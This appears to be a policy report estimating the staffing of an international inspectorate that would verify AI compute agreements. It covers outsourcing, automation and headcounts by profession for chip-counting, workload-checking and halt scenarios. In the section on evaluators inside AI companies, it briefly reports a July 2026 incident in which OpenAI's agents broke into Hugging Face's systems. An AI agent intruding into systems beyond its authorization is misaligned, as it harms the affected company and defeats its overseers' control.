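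Each side could instead run its own model on the same evidence, much as Cankaya proposed that each side recompute workloads on its own machines. People would then need to examine every workload that either model flags, because if they examined only those that both flag, either side could protect its own violations by building a model that never flagged them. Suppose each model wrongly flags 1 percent of 10,000 honest workloads a year, and their errors are independent. People would have 199 cases to examine, compared with one if they examined only the workloads that both models flag. At half a day per case, the 199 cases would take about 100 working days a year, less than half of one person's time.

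Better models would not remove the accountability objection. A finding of violation can lead to sanctions or the end of a treaty, and the accused government will want to know who reached it and on what evidence. When Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, governments could question him and his staff, but nobody can question a program in that way or dismiss it for carelessness.

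Experts at a workshop in Vienna in January 2025 similarly concluded that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance, according to the IAEA's summary of their discussions, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). They noted that language models produce plausible but false answers and that people cannot always explain how a model reached its result. Models have improved a great deal since then, so false answers may be less of a concern now. But the participants also wanted people to keep control of the findings, even when a model is accurate.

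Most proposals therefore keep a person in the decision. Scher would have software refer cases to human reviewers when needed, and the Joint Research Centre stresses that inspectors keep full control over the outcome of a camera review. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic challenge inspections, which would give machines a little more power. Each false reading would require at least one visit, or 16 inspector-days if the team also made the smaller chip count.

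Human confirmation protects a state from a false accusation, but it does not catch violations that the program misses, because nobody looks at the cases it clears. Inspectors would also have to recheck a random sample of those cases. This adds little work when the pool is large, since 299 rechecks again give a 95 percent chance of finding an error if the program wrongly cleared 1 percent. When the pool is small, it cancels much of the reduction in work. The European camera tool leaves 689 of 700 events without close examination, and inspectors would have to recheck about 240 of them for the same assurance. They would then examine 251 events instead of 11, so the tool would reduce their work by 64 percent instead of 98.

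## Which work could be outsourced

Outsourcing means giving some of the inspectorate's work to people it does not employ. Unlike automation, it still requires people to do the work, and the inspectorate's own staff have to check it. But the inspectorate needs fewer employees and can use skills it could not afford to hire. The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO all rely on outsiders. The risks are that outsiders have a stake in the result, learn secrets, depend on the inspected state, or come from a country that one of the parties does not trust.

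### Outside laboratories

IAEA inspectors collect samples of nuclear material, and environmental samples that could reveal secret work. The agency analyzes them at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, and in a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 states and the European Commission. China, Russia and the United States take part. The IAEA regularly runs exercises that compare the laboratories' measurements to check the quality of the results.

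The OPCW has a similar network with stricter entry rules. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, including two each in China, Russia and the United States and one in Iran. A laboratory needs accreditation and at least two A's and a B in its last three tests, and it normally has to take a test every year. The OPCW has temporarily suspended four of the 29, which means they receive no samples. The only laboratories with a C or a D in 2024 or 2025 were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The tests also rely partly on the network, since a South Korean laboratory on the list helped to prepare the samples for one of them (OPCW, 2026).

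The OPCW also divides a sample between at least two laboratories, so no single state's chemists decide the result. The laboratories all sign confidentiality agreements, and the organization does not disclose which of them worked on which case, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

Both bodies do the first and last steps themselves. Their inspectors collect the samples, and at the IAEA only staff members sit in the groups that evaluate each state. After a laboratory reports how enriched a uranium particle is, the staff decide whether the state has explained it.

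An AI inspectorate could send equipment to outside laboratories in the same way. The laboratories could look for weaknesses in cameras, seals and network taps, or examine a server that an inspector suspects is a replica. None of this equipment needs to contain a developer's secrets. The inspectorate could test each laboratory by sending it ten servers, a few of them with slower chips than labelled. It would need a few engineers of its own to prepare these tests and settle disagreements between laboratories.

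Recomputation is much harder to outsource, because the sample consists of a developer's code and data. Several of the OPCW's laboratories belong to armed forces, including one at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and American and Chinese AI companies would not send their training code to each other's military laboratories. Removing the company's name would not help much, since so few companies train frontier models that a good engineer could probably guess the owner. The machines would have to stay at the inspected site, as in Cankaya's design. The inspectorate could still use outside technicians to run them if the two governments employed those technicians, since each side would trust its own.

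### Work that states do

Besides paying their dues, 23 states and the European Commission run support programs for the IAEA's inspections. In the year to June 2025, these programs covered 281 tasks in 28 technical areas. Germany's program delivered software for a handheld radiation detector, the US program supplied a system for checking uranium cylinders, and the Swedish and Finnish programs helped test a robot for spent-fuel ponds. More than 60 tasks concerned training. Of the 78 training courses the agency held that year, 34 took place outside Vienna, mostly at member states' nuclear plants, because inspectors have to practice in real plants.

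Training is probably the easiest part to copy. A state that lent the inspectorate a working data hall for a few weeks a year would save it from building its own. Donated equipment would be harder to accept. China's government would see a network tap developed in the United States and installed in a Chinese data center as a possible listening device, so the inspectorate would have to examine the design in detail before using it. It would also need staff to manage the programs. Assuming one employee could look after ten tasks, 281 tasks would occupy 28 people.

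Under the test-ban treaty, host states own and operate the CTBTO's monitoring stations under the authority of its secretariat in Vienna, which receives the data. Member states can also obtain the raw data and check the secretariat's analysis. A host that wanted to hide an explosion could switch off its station, but sensors in other countries would still detect the shock. AI has no equivalent protection, because the only instruments that can record what a chip is doing are in the same building, and the operator controls the electricity.

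The operator's employees could still do simple upkeep, such as replacing cables and power supplies. Suppose each of 200 sites needs a two-day technician visit every month, including travel. That is 4,800 days a year, or 80 technicians at 60 field days each. If the operator's employees did the simple upkeep and the inspectorate's technicians came only twice a year, about 13 would be enough. The operator's employees must not be able to open the device or reach its keys, so the inspectorate would have to seal the housing and have each device sign its data.

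National accounting offices prepare the declarations that the IAEA checks. The agency says its effectiveness depends largely on these offices and how well they cooperate. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, and it sends advisory missions to states that ask for them. The offices belong to the inspected states, but this conflict of interest does little harm as long as inspectors still check the accounts.

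For AI, the counterpart would be a national register of chips. The United States already has part of one. Data centers with a special export authorization must keep inventory logs and report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as Avellar and Grunewald note. If headquarters received four inventories a year from each of 500 sites, and each took one person a day to clean up, the work would occupy more than nine people. National offices could reduce that to one or two by delivering the data in a single format, although the inspectorate might first have to train some of them.

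### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose outside auditors for American export controls because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million the administration has requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027 would not be enough, even if Congress approved it. Private auditors would check shipping documents, visit data centers, direct video tours, and review whether exporters had investigated their customers. BIS would accredit them, as bodies in other industries accredit firms that trace sustainable commodities through supply chains. No such system exists for chips yet. For details, they refer to Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*.

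The main weakness of a market for auditors is that the audited company usually chooses and pays them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) observes that this gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. It would be better for the inspectorate to assign auditors to sites at random and pay them from a fee on every declared chip. This would not remove every conflict of interest, because, as the paper also notes, many publicly appointed auditors do consulting work that compromises them.

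Supervising private auditors would use up a good part of the savings in inspectors. In the earlier example, 200 sites with four visits a year need 213 inspectors at 60 field days each. If private auditors made three of the four visits, the inspectorate would need only 53. But suppose ten firms shared the 600 audits, and one firm falsified six of its 60 reports. To have a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one of those six, inspectors would have to repeat 23 of the firm's visits. They would not know which firm was dishonest, so they would have to repeat 23 for each of the ten, which would take 61 more inspectors, for a total of about 115. If they repeated only six visits per firm, they would need 69 inspectors in all, but the chance of catching the firm would fall to 48 percent. They would also have to return before the operator could put the missing chips back.

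Rival governments might accept private auditors only in certain places. Beijing would have little faith in an American firm's report on an American data center, and the same would be true of Washington and Chinese firms. Using firms from third countries would help, as would pairing auditors from the two sides, though pairing doubles the number of people operators have to let in. Auditors would also learn where chips are. The inspectorate could limit what each firm learns by giving it the serial numbers for a single visit and keeping the full list itself.

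### How much auditing governments do themselves

Stein and colleagues studied nine systems for auditing high-risk industries, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe and poorly understood, verification was expensive and information was sensitive. They left more to private firms where there was a great deal to audit, as with radio devices and annual reports. Nine cases cannot show which arrangement works better, and Stein and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

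From these cases they derive a procedure for AI. The first step is to ask how critical an audit is, the second is to ask who has or could build the necessary staff, skills and access, and the third is to pick the type of auditor that fits both answers. They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's internal workings or concern national security. Private firms under public supervision could audit management procedures and most security systems, and run simple tests that only require asking a model questions.

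Under Stein and colleagues' procedure, an inspectorate would outsource chip counts and have its own staff read training code. But they assume a single country, where a government auditor is more neutral than one hired by the company being audited. In international inspections, a government auditor may work for one of the rival countries, in which case auditors' nationality would matter as much as whether they are public or private.

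The same study estimates that a public body auditing AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of full-time employees, one of the few published staffing figures for this work. Stein and colleagues took the number of public employees in comparable American regimes and scaled it to the revenue of the American generative AI industry, $25 billion in 2024. They call the result a first, simplistic estimate and acknowledge that revenue may not track the demand for audits. If revenue rose to $100 billion, the estimate would quadruple, even if the same few companies released the same number of models.

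They also assume that collecting evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. As a rough check, suppose five developers each release two major models a year, and auditors test each model for three threats, spending a month on each. Thirty tests with 12 auditors each would take 360 person-months, or a year's work for 30 full-time employees. The rest of the public staff in their estimate would have to work on security and governance audits, supervision of private firms, and support. An inspectorate that checked only compute would need little of this work, so their estimate of "hundreds" is a better guide to the staff needed to regulate AI companies than to the staff needed for a chip-counting agreement.

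Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, life sciences and several other sectors first learned from doing the work or from continued access to information, then wrote clearer guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. An inspectorate would be shortest of staff in its first years, before it had learned enough to write guidelines for outside auditors. Outsiders could probably start counting chips within a year or two because a checklist already exists, but the review of training code would have to wait.

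### Chip makers and satellite companies

Chip makers know best where new chips go, and Avellar and Grunewald would have them set up the whole system for checking locations, from the software update to the network of servers. This would save the inspectorate money, but the companies earn more when they sell more chips. American law also limits their responsibility after a sale. Nvidia is not liable when a distributor's customer diverts chips unless it knew of the plan, although it may not deliberately avoid finding out. Its records are therefore likely to be good for the first sale and patchy for later ones. A company's own staff can also be involved in smuggling. For example, the men charged in the Super Micro case include an executive and another senior employee.

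Inspectors could compare the records of companies with different interests. Suppose a chip plant reports that it delivered a million working H100s to the designer, and the designer reports that it sold 960,000 and has 30,000 in storage. The missing 10,000 would be enough for a declarable site. A few analysts could make such comparisons for the whole industry, because it has so few plants and designers. The method would fail if the plant and the designer conspired, so inspectors would still need posts at the plants. China would hardly accept a finding about chip locations that rested only on servers run by an American company, and would presumably ask for landmark servers that both sides could examine.

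Satellite imagery is the least troublesome work to outsource. Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and lower-resolution images are free. If the inspectorate bought a monthly image of five square kilometers around each of 200 sites, it would pay $180,000 a year at $15 and $3.6 million at $300. The companies have little stake in the result, and the inspectorate can buy a second image of the same place from a competitor. An order reveals which site interests the inspectorate, but the inspectorate could hide a suspicion by ordering images of many other places at the same time. A government could also forbid a company to sell, which is a reason to use suppliers from several countries.

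The inspectorate's own analysts should interpret the images, because a misreading could start a challenge inspection. The Federation of American Scientists warns that data center layouts vary widely and that some sites in hot, dry countries house their electrical substations indoors.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into his company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic has gone further so far. It first chose the consulting firm Accenture, and in October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the team has six researchers,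 with company laptops and office space. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires less than Altman promised.

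Evaluators inside a company could be very useful to an inspectorate that checks workloads, because they would probably hear about a large training run without having to reconstruct it from logs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case where the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the argument, since OpenAI signed it up seven weeks later, but the point about timing is sound and also applies to a forbidden training run, which happens before there is a model to test.

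Some evaluators are more independent than others. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR has more freedom to publish, but it works on the company's premises and at its invitation.

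An inspectorate would also need information that the companies want to protect. Anthropic gives details of compute and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and a compute agreement depends on these figures. A published assessment would therefore not be enough, and the agreement would have to give evaluators the right to pass the figures to the inspectorate in confidence.

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". Employees would be in a stronger position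 if the agreement itself protected conversations with inspectors.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's internal documents. He contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, a comparison Anthropic itself had invited. Six evaluators at each of five developers would make 30 people, and at $500,000 each, the industry pay assumed earlier, they would cost $15 million a year. The inspectorate would have trouble hiring that many itself, which is a reason to rely on outside evaluators. But Beijing would not accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, so one inspector from each side would have to work alongside every team, or ten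 people for five developers.

### What could leave the inspectorate

The table lists the work that outsiders could do and what the inspectorate would have to do to rely on it. The amounts of supervision are judgments based on the examples above.

| Work | Outsiders | Supervision by the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Testing equipment and suspect chips | Laboratories in several countries | Two laboratories per item and a blind test every year |
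| Upkeep of cameras and sensors | Site operators | Sealed devices and two technician visits a year |
| Preparing inventories | National offices | Chip counts on site |
| Routine chip counts | Auditors whom the inspectorate assigns and pays | The first visit to each site, and repeats of 10 to 40 percent of audits |
| Taking satellite images | Several commercial providers | Its own analysts interpret the images |
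| Recording sales and locations | Chip makers | Comparison between companies and posts at the plants |
| Following model development | Evaluators inside companies | One inspector from each side with every team |

Outsiders should not choose the samples, hold the complete list of chips or write the findings. An outsider who chose the samples could steer inspectors away from a violation, and one who held the list could sell it. A finding against a state will carry more weight if the people who wrote it answer to all the parties. The inspectorate's own staff should also lead challenge inspections, although most of the team could be experts on call, as the test-ban treaty allows.

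Under a halt agreement, guarding idle chips could be the largest job to outsource. States could lend the 510 people needed for two round-the-clock posts at 50 sites, since the work takes little expertise. The inspectorate would still want its own supervisor at each site on weekdays, which takes about 61 people. Lent guards would answer to their own governments, so the inspectorate would have to mix nationalities on every shift and move people between sites. It would also need a reserve, because a state that lost interest in the agreement could call its guards home within days.

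## An estimate of total headcount by profession

An inspectorate would need about 1,000 people under a chip-counting agreement, 1,500 under a workload-checking agreement and 4,900 under a halt agreement. These totals are this report's own calculations from the site counts, staffing figures and task list given earlier, with assumptions where no figure exists. The margins are wide, and chip counting could take as few as 350 people or as many as 4,000 if every uncertain input were off in the same direction.

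### Field days and support staff at the IAEA

All three totals depend on two of the weakest inputs, the number of days a year an inspector can spend in the field and the number of support staff the technical staff need. The earlier estimates of both came from the IAEA's budget, but the agency has also published some direct figures. *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* (Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei) reports that around 280 inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field in 2021, or about 52 days each. Total field days have been fairly stable, at 13,248 in 2015 and over 14,000 in 2023.

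The IAEA has also said that its inspectors are on the road around 100 days a year. That figure probably includes travel and other trips. An inspector-day here also includes travel, so the right number of inspector-days per inspector per year is between 52 and 100. The estimates use 60 because staff in a new field would need a lot of training.

Inspectors may also spend less time on the floor each day than the seven hours assumed in the earlier chip count. Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei describe a day in which a long drive, half an hour at security, a meeting and a records review leave four to six hours for the inspection itself. At six hours, each visit would take an extra day, raising the total per visit from 16 inspector-days to 20. The estimates keep 16 because chip inspectors need no protective suits and the visit already allows time for meetings. Using 20 would add about 107 people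 to the chip-counting total.

More than 900 people do the IAEA's verification work, according to *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* by Massimo Aparo, who heads the agency's safeguards department. The IAEA's *Faces of Safeguards* (2017) put the number at over 800 a year or so earlier. Both figures are close to the 860 estimated from the budget. Adding 28 percent to the 900 for agency-wide services brings the total to about 1,150, or three other employees for every inspector.

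Many of those employees do technical work, such as repairing cameras or analyzing samples, which a task-by-task estimate counts separately. The IAEA budget helps to separate them from support staff. Information technology, management, planning and training cost €45.7 million of the verification budget. Verification's share of agency-wide services is about €47 million, or €35 million after excluding the roughly one quarter spent on building management and shared security. Together, these support costs come to about €0.64 for every euro spent on technical work. The estimates therefore use a ratio of 0.6 support staff per technical employee, though spending is an imperfect guide to headcount because the technology budget also buys equipment.

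### Scaling from the existing bodies

The table applies the existing bodies' staffing ratios to 500 AI data centers that each receive two inspections a year. It assumes that 190 states join the agreement and that 40 of them have a data center large enough to declare. The IAEA column uses the updated staff number of 1,150, but the OPCW and CTBTO numbers are still assumptions.

| Ratio applied | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
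|---|---|---|---|
| Staff per site, 500 sites | 410 | 50 | 450 |
| Staff per inspection, 1,000 inspections | 380 | 2,080 | – |
| Staff per state, 190 members | 1,150 | 490 | 300 |
| Staff per state, 40 states with data centers | 240 | 100 | 60 |

The smallest and largest estimates both come from OPCW staffing ratios. Its ratio of staff per site gives 20 people for 200 sites, while its ratio of staff per inspection gives about 9,200 people for 1,100 sites inspected four times a year. A planner could justify almost any budget by choosing the ratio.

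Scaling by inspector-days works better because it accounts for how long inspections last. The IAEA has about 1,150 staff for 14,600 inspector-days. Two counts a year at 500 data centers take 16,000 inspector-days, which would require about 1,260 people at the same ratio. This estimate still assumes that a compute inspectorate would need as many laboratories, instruments and analysts per inspector as the IAEA has.

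### Building up a chip-counting agreement

The central case has 500 declared sites. Inspectors count the chips at each site twice a year, close to the IAEA's average of 2.1 verifications per site. A technician also visits each site twice a year to service cameras and seals, so the inspectorate could have someone at every site once a quarter.

The field staff are:

- *Chip counts:* 500 sites × 2 counts × 16 inspector-days / 60 field days = 267 people.
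- *Chip, memory and packaging plants:* 20 plants × 2 permanent posts × 5.14 people per post = 206.
- *Equipment upkeep:* 500 sites × 2 visits × 2 days / 60 = 33.
- *Challenge inspections:* 10 a year × 10 inspectors × 14 days / 60 = 23.

There is no precedent for the length of a challenge inspection at a data center, so the figure comes from the IAEA, which says a full inventory at a large nuclear facility might take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. Ten challenges a year is an assumption, and probably a high one, but staffing for that many keeps a trained team available.

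Together these tasks take 529 people. The counting, plant and challenge teams have one chip and data-center specialist for every three technicians, as proposed earlier. The total is therefore 124 specialists and 405 technicians, including those who service equipment.

Headquarters and the laboratory need another 105 technical staff. Twenty security engineers test cameras, seals and other devices, and five machine-learning engineers advise on thresholds. The remaining 80 are analysts, accountants and statisticians: one for each of the 40 countries with declared sites, one for each of 20 large chip and cloud companies, and one for every 25 sites to reconcile inventories with sales data and satellite images. These numbers are all assumptions, although the earlier calculation for processing inventories accounts for about half of the last group.

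The inspectorate needs 380 support staff, at 0.6 for each of its 634 technical employees. They would be managers, lawyers, interpreters, trainers, and IT, logistics and security staff, and some of them would run the whistleblower channel. This brings the total headcount to 1,014.

### Adding workload checks

A workload-checking agreement covers the same 500 sites and adds these tasks:

- *Installing network taps and sensors:* 40 inspector-days per site, repeated every five years, takes 67 people. Half are specialists who search the building for hidden cables.
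- *Servicing them:* two more technician visits per site each year take 33.
- *Guarding and running trusted machines:* six permanent posts take 31.
- *Testing monitoring devices:* ten more security engineers for each of four chip designs make 40.
- *Recomputing workloads:* 3 × 2,995 checks a year at two days each take 85 machine-learning engineers.
- *Testing models:* 30 machine-learning engineers, the number in the earlier rough check on Stein and colleagues' estimate.
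- *Checking chip-hour accounts:* another analyst for every 25 sites makes 20.
- *Interviews:* 1,000 a year at one inspector-day each take 17.

The estimate for trusted machines follows one scheme of Harack and colleagues, which requires a mutually verified data center as well as verification hardware in other data centers. Baker and colleagues also list small, mutually secured computing clusters among the infrastructure that verification still lacks. Six posts would be enough to staff one such center with guards and operators from both sides. If the United States and China each wanted a center on its own territory, the number would double to twelve.

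The recomputation figure is based on a separate sample of 2,995 workloads each for the United States, China and the rest of the world. As calculated earlier, that is enough for a 95 percent chance of catching a cheat who hides a thousand pieces of a forbidden run among a million workloads, if every check works. The calculation pools each year's workloads. Parties that wanted the same assurance every quarter would need four times the annual sample and about 250 more engineers.

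The agreement needs 1,530 staff, of whom 956 are technical and 574 are support. Checking what chips compute takes about 50% more people than counting them, but the number of machine-learning engineers rises from five to 120.

### Adding a halt

The halt agreement follows the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. Its central case depends on more guesses than the other two, including the number of places to monitor. It assumes the same 500 large sites plus 1,500 smaller facilities where states have gathered most of the clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

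The draft calls for ongoing physical access at first, so each of the 100 largest sites gets two posts staffed around the clock and a specialist on weekdays. The posts take 1,028 people and the specialists 122. Another 427 people count the chips at the other 400 large sites every quarter, because the draft requires states to update their registers at least every 90 days. Sending two technicians to each smaller facility for two days, twice a year, takes 200 people. Doubling the number of challenge inspections takes 47 people in all, and witnessing 1,000 transfers or destructions of chips a year, at four inspector-days each, takes 67.

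Restrictions on training and research add the following work:

- *Approving training runs:* 10,000 clusters request 50 approvals a year each. Software settles 80 percent, and the rest take half an hour each, or 29 engineers.
- *Auditing research organizations:* two resident auditors on weekdays at each of 50 organizations make 122.
- *Reviewing research plans and papers:* 20,000 submissions a year at half a day each take 47.
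- *Interviewing researchers:* 5,000 interviews a year, a quarter of the assumed 20,000 researchers, take 83 analysts.

Approving runs could take more staff than all the other tasks combined. If negotiators kept the clause that requires inspectors at the facility to approve each run, and the inspectorate put one person in each of the 10,000 clusters on weekdays, it would need about 12,200 people for this task alone. The central case assumes that negotiators would allow remote approval.

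Headquarters also grows. The draft makes the international body responsible for research on better monitoring, so the estimate adds 40 security engineers. Analysts cover 100 countries instead of 40 and keep records for 2,000 facilities instead of 500. The total is 4,865 people. This excludes the people who would find existing chips, because Scher and colleagues expect national intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to do that.

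### The totals by profession

The table groups the staff of the three central cases by profession. Small differences from the figures above are due to rounding.

| Profession | Chip-counting | Workload-checking | Halt | How calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and equipment technicians | 405 | 502 | 1,934 | Three quarters of counting, plant and challenge teams; equipment upkeep; half of installation; trusted machines; in a halt, guards, visits to small facilities and chip transfers |
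| Chip and data-center specialists | 124 | 157 | 325 | A quarter of counting, plant and challenge teams; half of installation; in a halt, one weekday post at each guarded site |
| Cryptographers and security engineers | 20 | 60 | 100 | Assumed teams for device testing, four chip designs and, in a halt, research |
| Machine-learning engineers | 5 | 120 | 318 | Thresholds; workload checks; model tests; in a halt, approvals, resident audits and research reviews |
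| Arms-control analysts, accountants and statisticians | 80 | 117 | 363 | Countries with declared sites; 20 companies; one per 25 sites for each kind of record; interviews |
| Support staff | 380 | 574 | 1,825 | 0.6 per technical employee |
| **Total** | **1,014** | **1,530** | **4,865** | |

Technicians are the largest technical group in every scenario, at a third or more of the staff. Machine-learning engineers, the focus of most discussions of pay, make up less than 1 percent of a chip-counting inspectorate and 6 to 8 percent of the staff in the other two scenarios. Employing 120 of them at $500,000 each would cost $60 million a year, as much as 570 inspectors at the middle of the IAEA and OPCW pay range. The inspectorate would also need 60 cryptographers and security engineers, more than the total number of people who attended the Berkeley workshop on verification.

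The mix of professions depends on a few judgments about who does what. If operators or governments insisted on a specialist in every pair of inspectors, for example, the chip-counting inspectorate would need 248 specialists instead of 124, and fewer technicians. The total would stay the same, but recruitment would be harder.

### Low and high totals

In the next table, all the uncertain inputs move in the same direction. The high figure of six posts per chip plant is based on the thirty inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant, and the high figure for workload checks is enough to catch a cheat who used half as many pieces. Under the halt agreement, there are twice as many counts at unguarded large sites as shown.

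| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large declared sites | 200 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Chip counts per site per year | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Field days per inspector per year | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Permanent posts per chip plant | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Workload checks per year in each of three pools | 299 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| Support staff per technical employee | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Halt only: sites with round-the-clock posts | 50 | 100 | 200 |
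| Halt only: smaller facilities | 500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| **Total, chip-counting agreement** | **350** | **1,010** | **3,970** |
| **Total, workload-checking agreement** | **560** | **1,530** | **5,020** |
| **Total, halt agreement** | **2,050** | **4,870** | **15,660** |

Combinations such as 1,100 sites and inspectors with few field days are unlikely, since nothing suggests that the two would occur together. The headcount ranges for chip-counting and halt agreements still overlap a great deal. A chip-counting agreement that covers many sites and requires frequent counts could need more people than a halt agreement that covers few sites.

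### Which inputs matter most

The workload-checking case has a central total of 1,530 people. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs deserve the most research or negotiation.

| Input changed | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days per chip count (4 or 80) | 1,210 | 3,240 |
| Declared sites (200 or 1,100) | 1,110 | 2,370 |
| Posts per chip plant (1 or 6) | 1,370 | 2,190 |
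| Chip counts per site per year (1 or 4) | 1,320 | 1,960 |
| Field days per inspector (100 or 50) | 1,250 | 1,670 |
| Support staff per technical employee (0.4 or 0.75) | 1,340 | 1,670 |
| Workload checks per pool (299 or 5,990) | 1,410 | 1,660 |

The total headcount depends most on how small a loss each count must detect. A count that must find a 0.1 percent loss instead of 1 percent takes 80 inspector-days, by the earlier estimate, which more than doubles the total. Negotiators could therefore add 1,700 people by changing one number in an annex. A count by live video takes four inspector-days. Avellar and Grunewald would move toward remote checks for export controls. They consider on-site inspections effective but too labor-intensive for routine use, and would keep them for high-risk exports and cases where remote checks have found something odd.

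The number of workload checks has little effect on total headcount, even across a twentyfold range, because most staff in a workload-checking agreement still visit buildings, watch plants or support people who do. Relaxing the checks would therefore save governments little on payroll, although they would need fewer of the engineers who are hardest to hire.

The evidence for how many days a year an inspector can spend in the field is weak, but this number has a limited effect on the total. Raising it to 100 days would reduce the total by only 18 percent, because the number of staff needed for permanent posts and desk work does not depend on it.

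### A high or a low size threshold

Total headcount rises linearly with the number of sites. With the other central assumptions unchanged, a chip-counting agreement needs about 500 people plus one per site, and a workload-checking agreement needs about 825 plus 1.4 per site. The fixed number covers staff for the chip plants, the country files and the laboratory, and the people who support them.

To compare thresholds, a planner also has to guess how many sites exceed each one. If a threshold ten times lower brought in five times as many sites, the totals would be:

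| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Assumed sites | Chip-counting | Workload-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 600 | 970 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,010 | 1,530 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,060 | 4,350 |

Raising the threshold from 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents reduces the headcount by fewer than 600, while lowering it to 1,000 adds at least 2,000 people. Small sites also don't need full inspections. If pairs of technicians made short visits to the 2,000 added sites, as in the halt agreement, the chip-counting total would be about 1,780 instead of 3,060. They would check fewer chips at each site, but fewer chips could go missing from a site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents.

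### Permanent posts or visits

If each inspector spends 60 days a year in the field, staffing one round-the-clock post for a year takes as much staff time as 19 chip counts. The halt agreement requires two such posts at each guarded site, which take as much staff time as a chip count every nine or ten days. Guarding the 100 largest sites, including the weekday specialists and support staff, takes 1,840 people, or 38 percent of the 4,870 needed under the agreement. If inspectors made monthly counts at those sites instead, the total would fall to about 3,540.

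Monthly counts would not be enough to enforce a halt, however, because a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Ansari argues that physical inspections are labor-intensive but cannot provide continuous monitoring. Replacing the two round-the-clock posts with weekday ones would require about 1,250 fewer people but would leave the site unwatched every night, long enough for such a run. Unwatched nights would matter much less under a chip-counting agreement, because moving thousands of chips takes time and leaves empty racks.

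Cameras could replace some of the guards. Scher and Thiergart think a data center's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to control what passes through its gates if both sides could monitor them, and that this would be feasible in less than two years. If joint monitoring replaced one of the two posts at each guarded site, the halt total would fall by about 820 people. Guards at the remaining post would still have to confirm that idle chips were off, because a gate camera cannot show this.

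### Full or minimal automation and outsourcing

The central case assumes enough automation, through seals and cameras, that teams need to count chips only twice a year. With minimal automation, inspectors would count chips at all 500 sites every quarter and technicians would visit monthly. A workload-checking agreement would then need about 2,170 people.

If the inspectorate had extensive help, location checks and seals would reduce the counts to one a year. Accredited auditors would do half of these counts, and inspectors would repeat a quarter of the auditors' visits. Operators would do simple upkeep, national offices would prepare the inventories, evaluators inside AI companies would do two thirds of the model testing, and software would halve the time it takes to check a workload. The inspectorate would need to add perhaps 20 security engineers to protect the location system and ten analysts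 to follow up alarms and supervise auditors. The total headcount would be about 1,100.

Automation and outsourcing together could halve the inspectorate's staff. Part of that reduction would only move work to outside auditors, who would need about 67 people for their half of the counts. The remaining staff would still include 206 monitors at chip plants.

Outsourcing could reduce the inspectorate's own staff by more under a halt agreement. If states lent all 1,028 guards, that staff would fall to about 3,840, or to 3,220 if the states also provided all the guards' support. The agreement as a whole would still need the same number of people.

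### Where the two methods agree and where they differ

For chip counting, the task-based total of 1,014 is about a fifth below the 1,260 from scaling the IAEA by inspector-days. However, the task-based total includes 206 monitors at chip plants, plus their support staff, and the scaled total includes no equivalent roles. Without these people, the task-based total falls to about 685, only a little more than half the scaled total.

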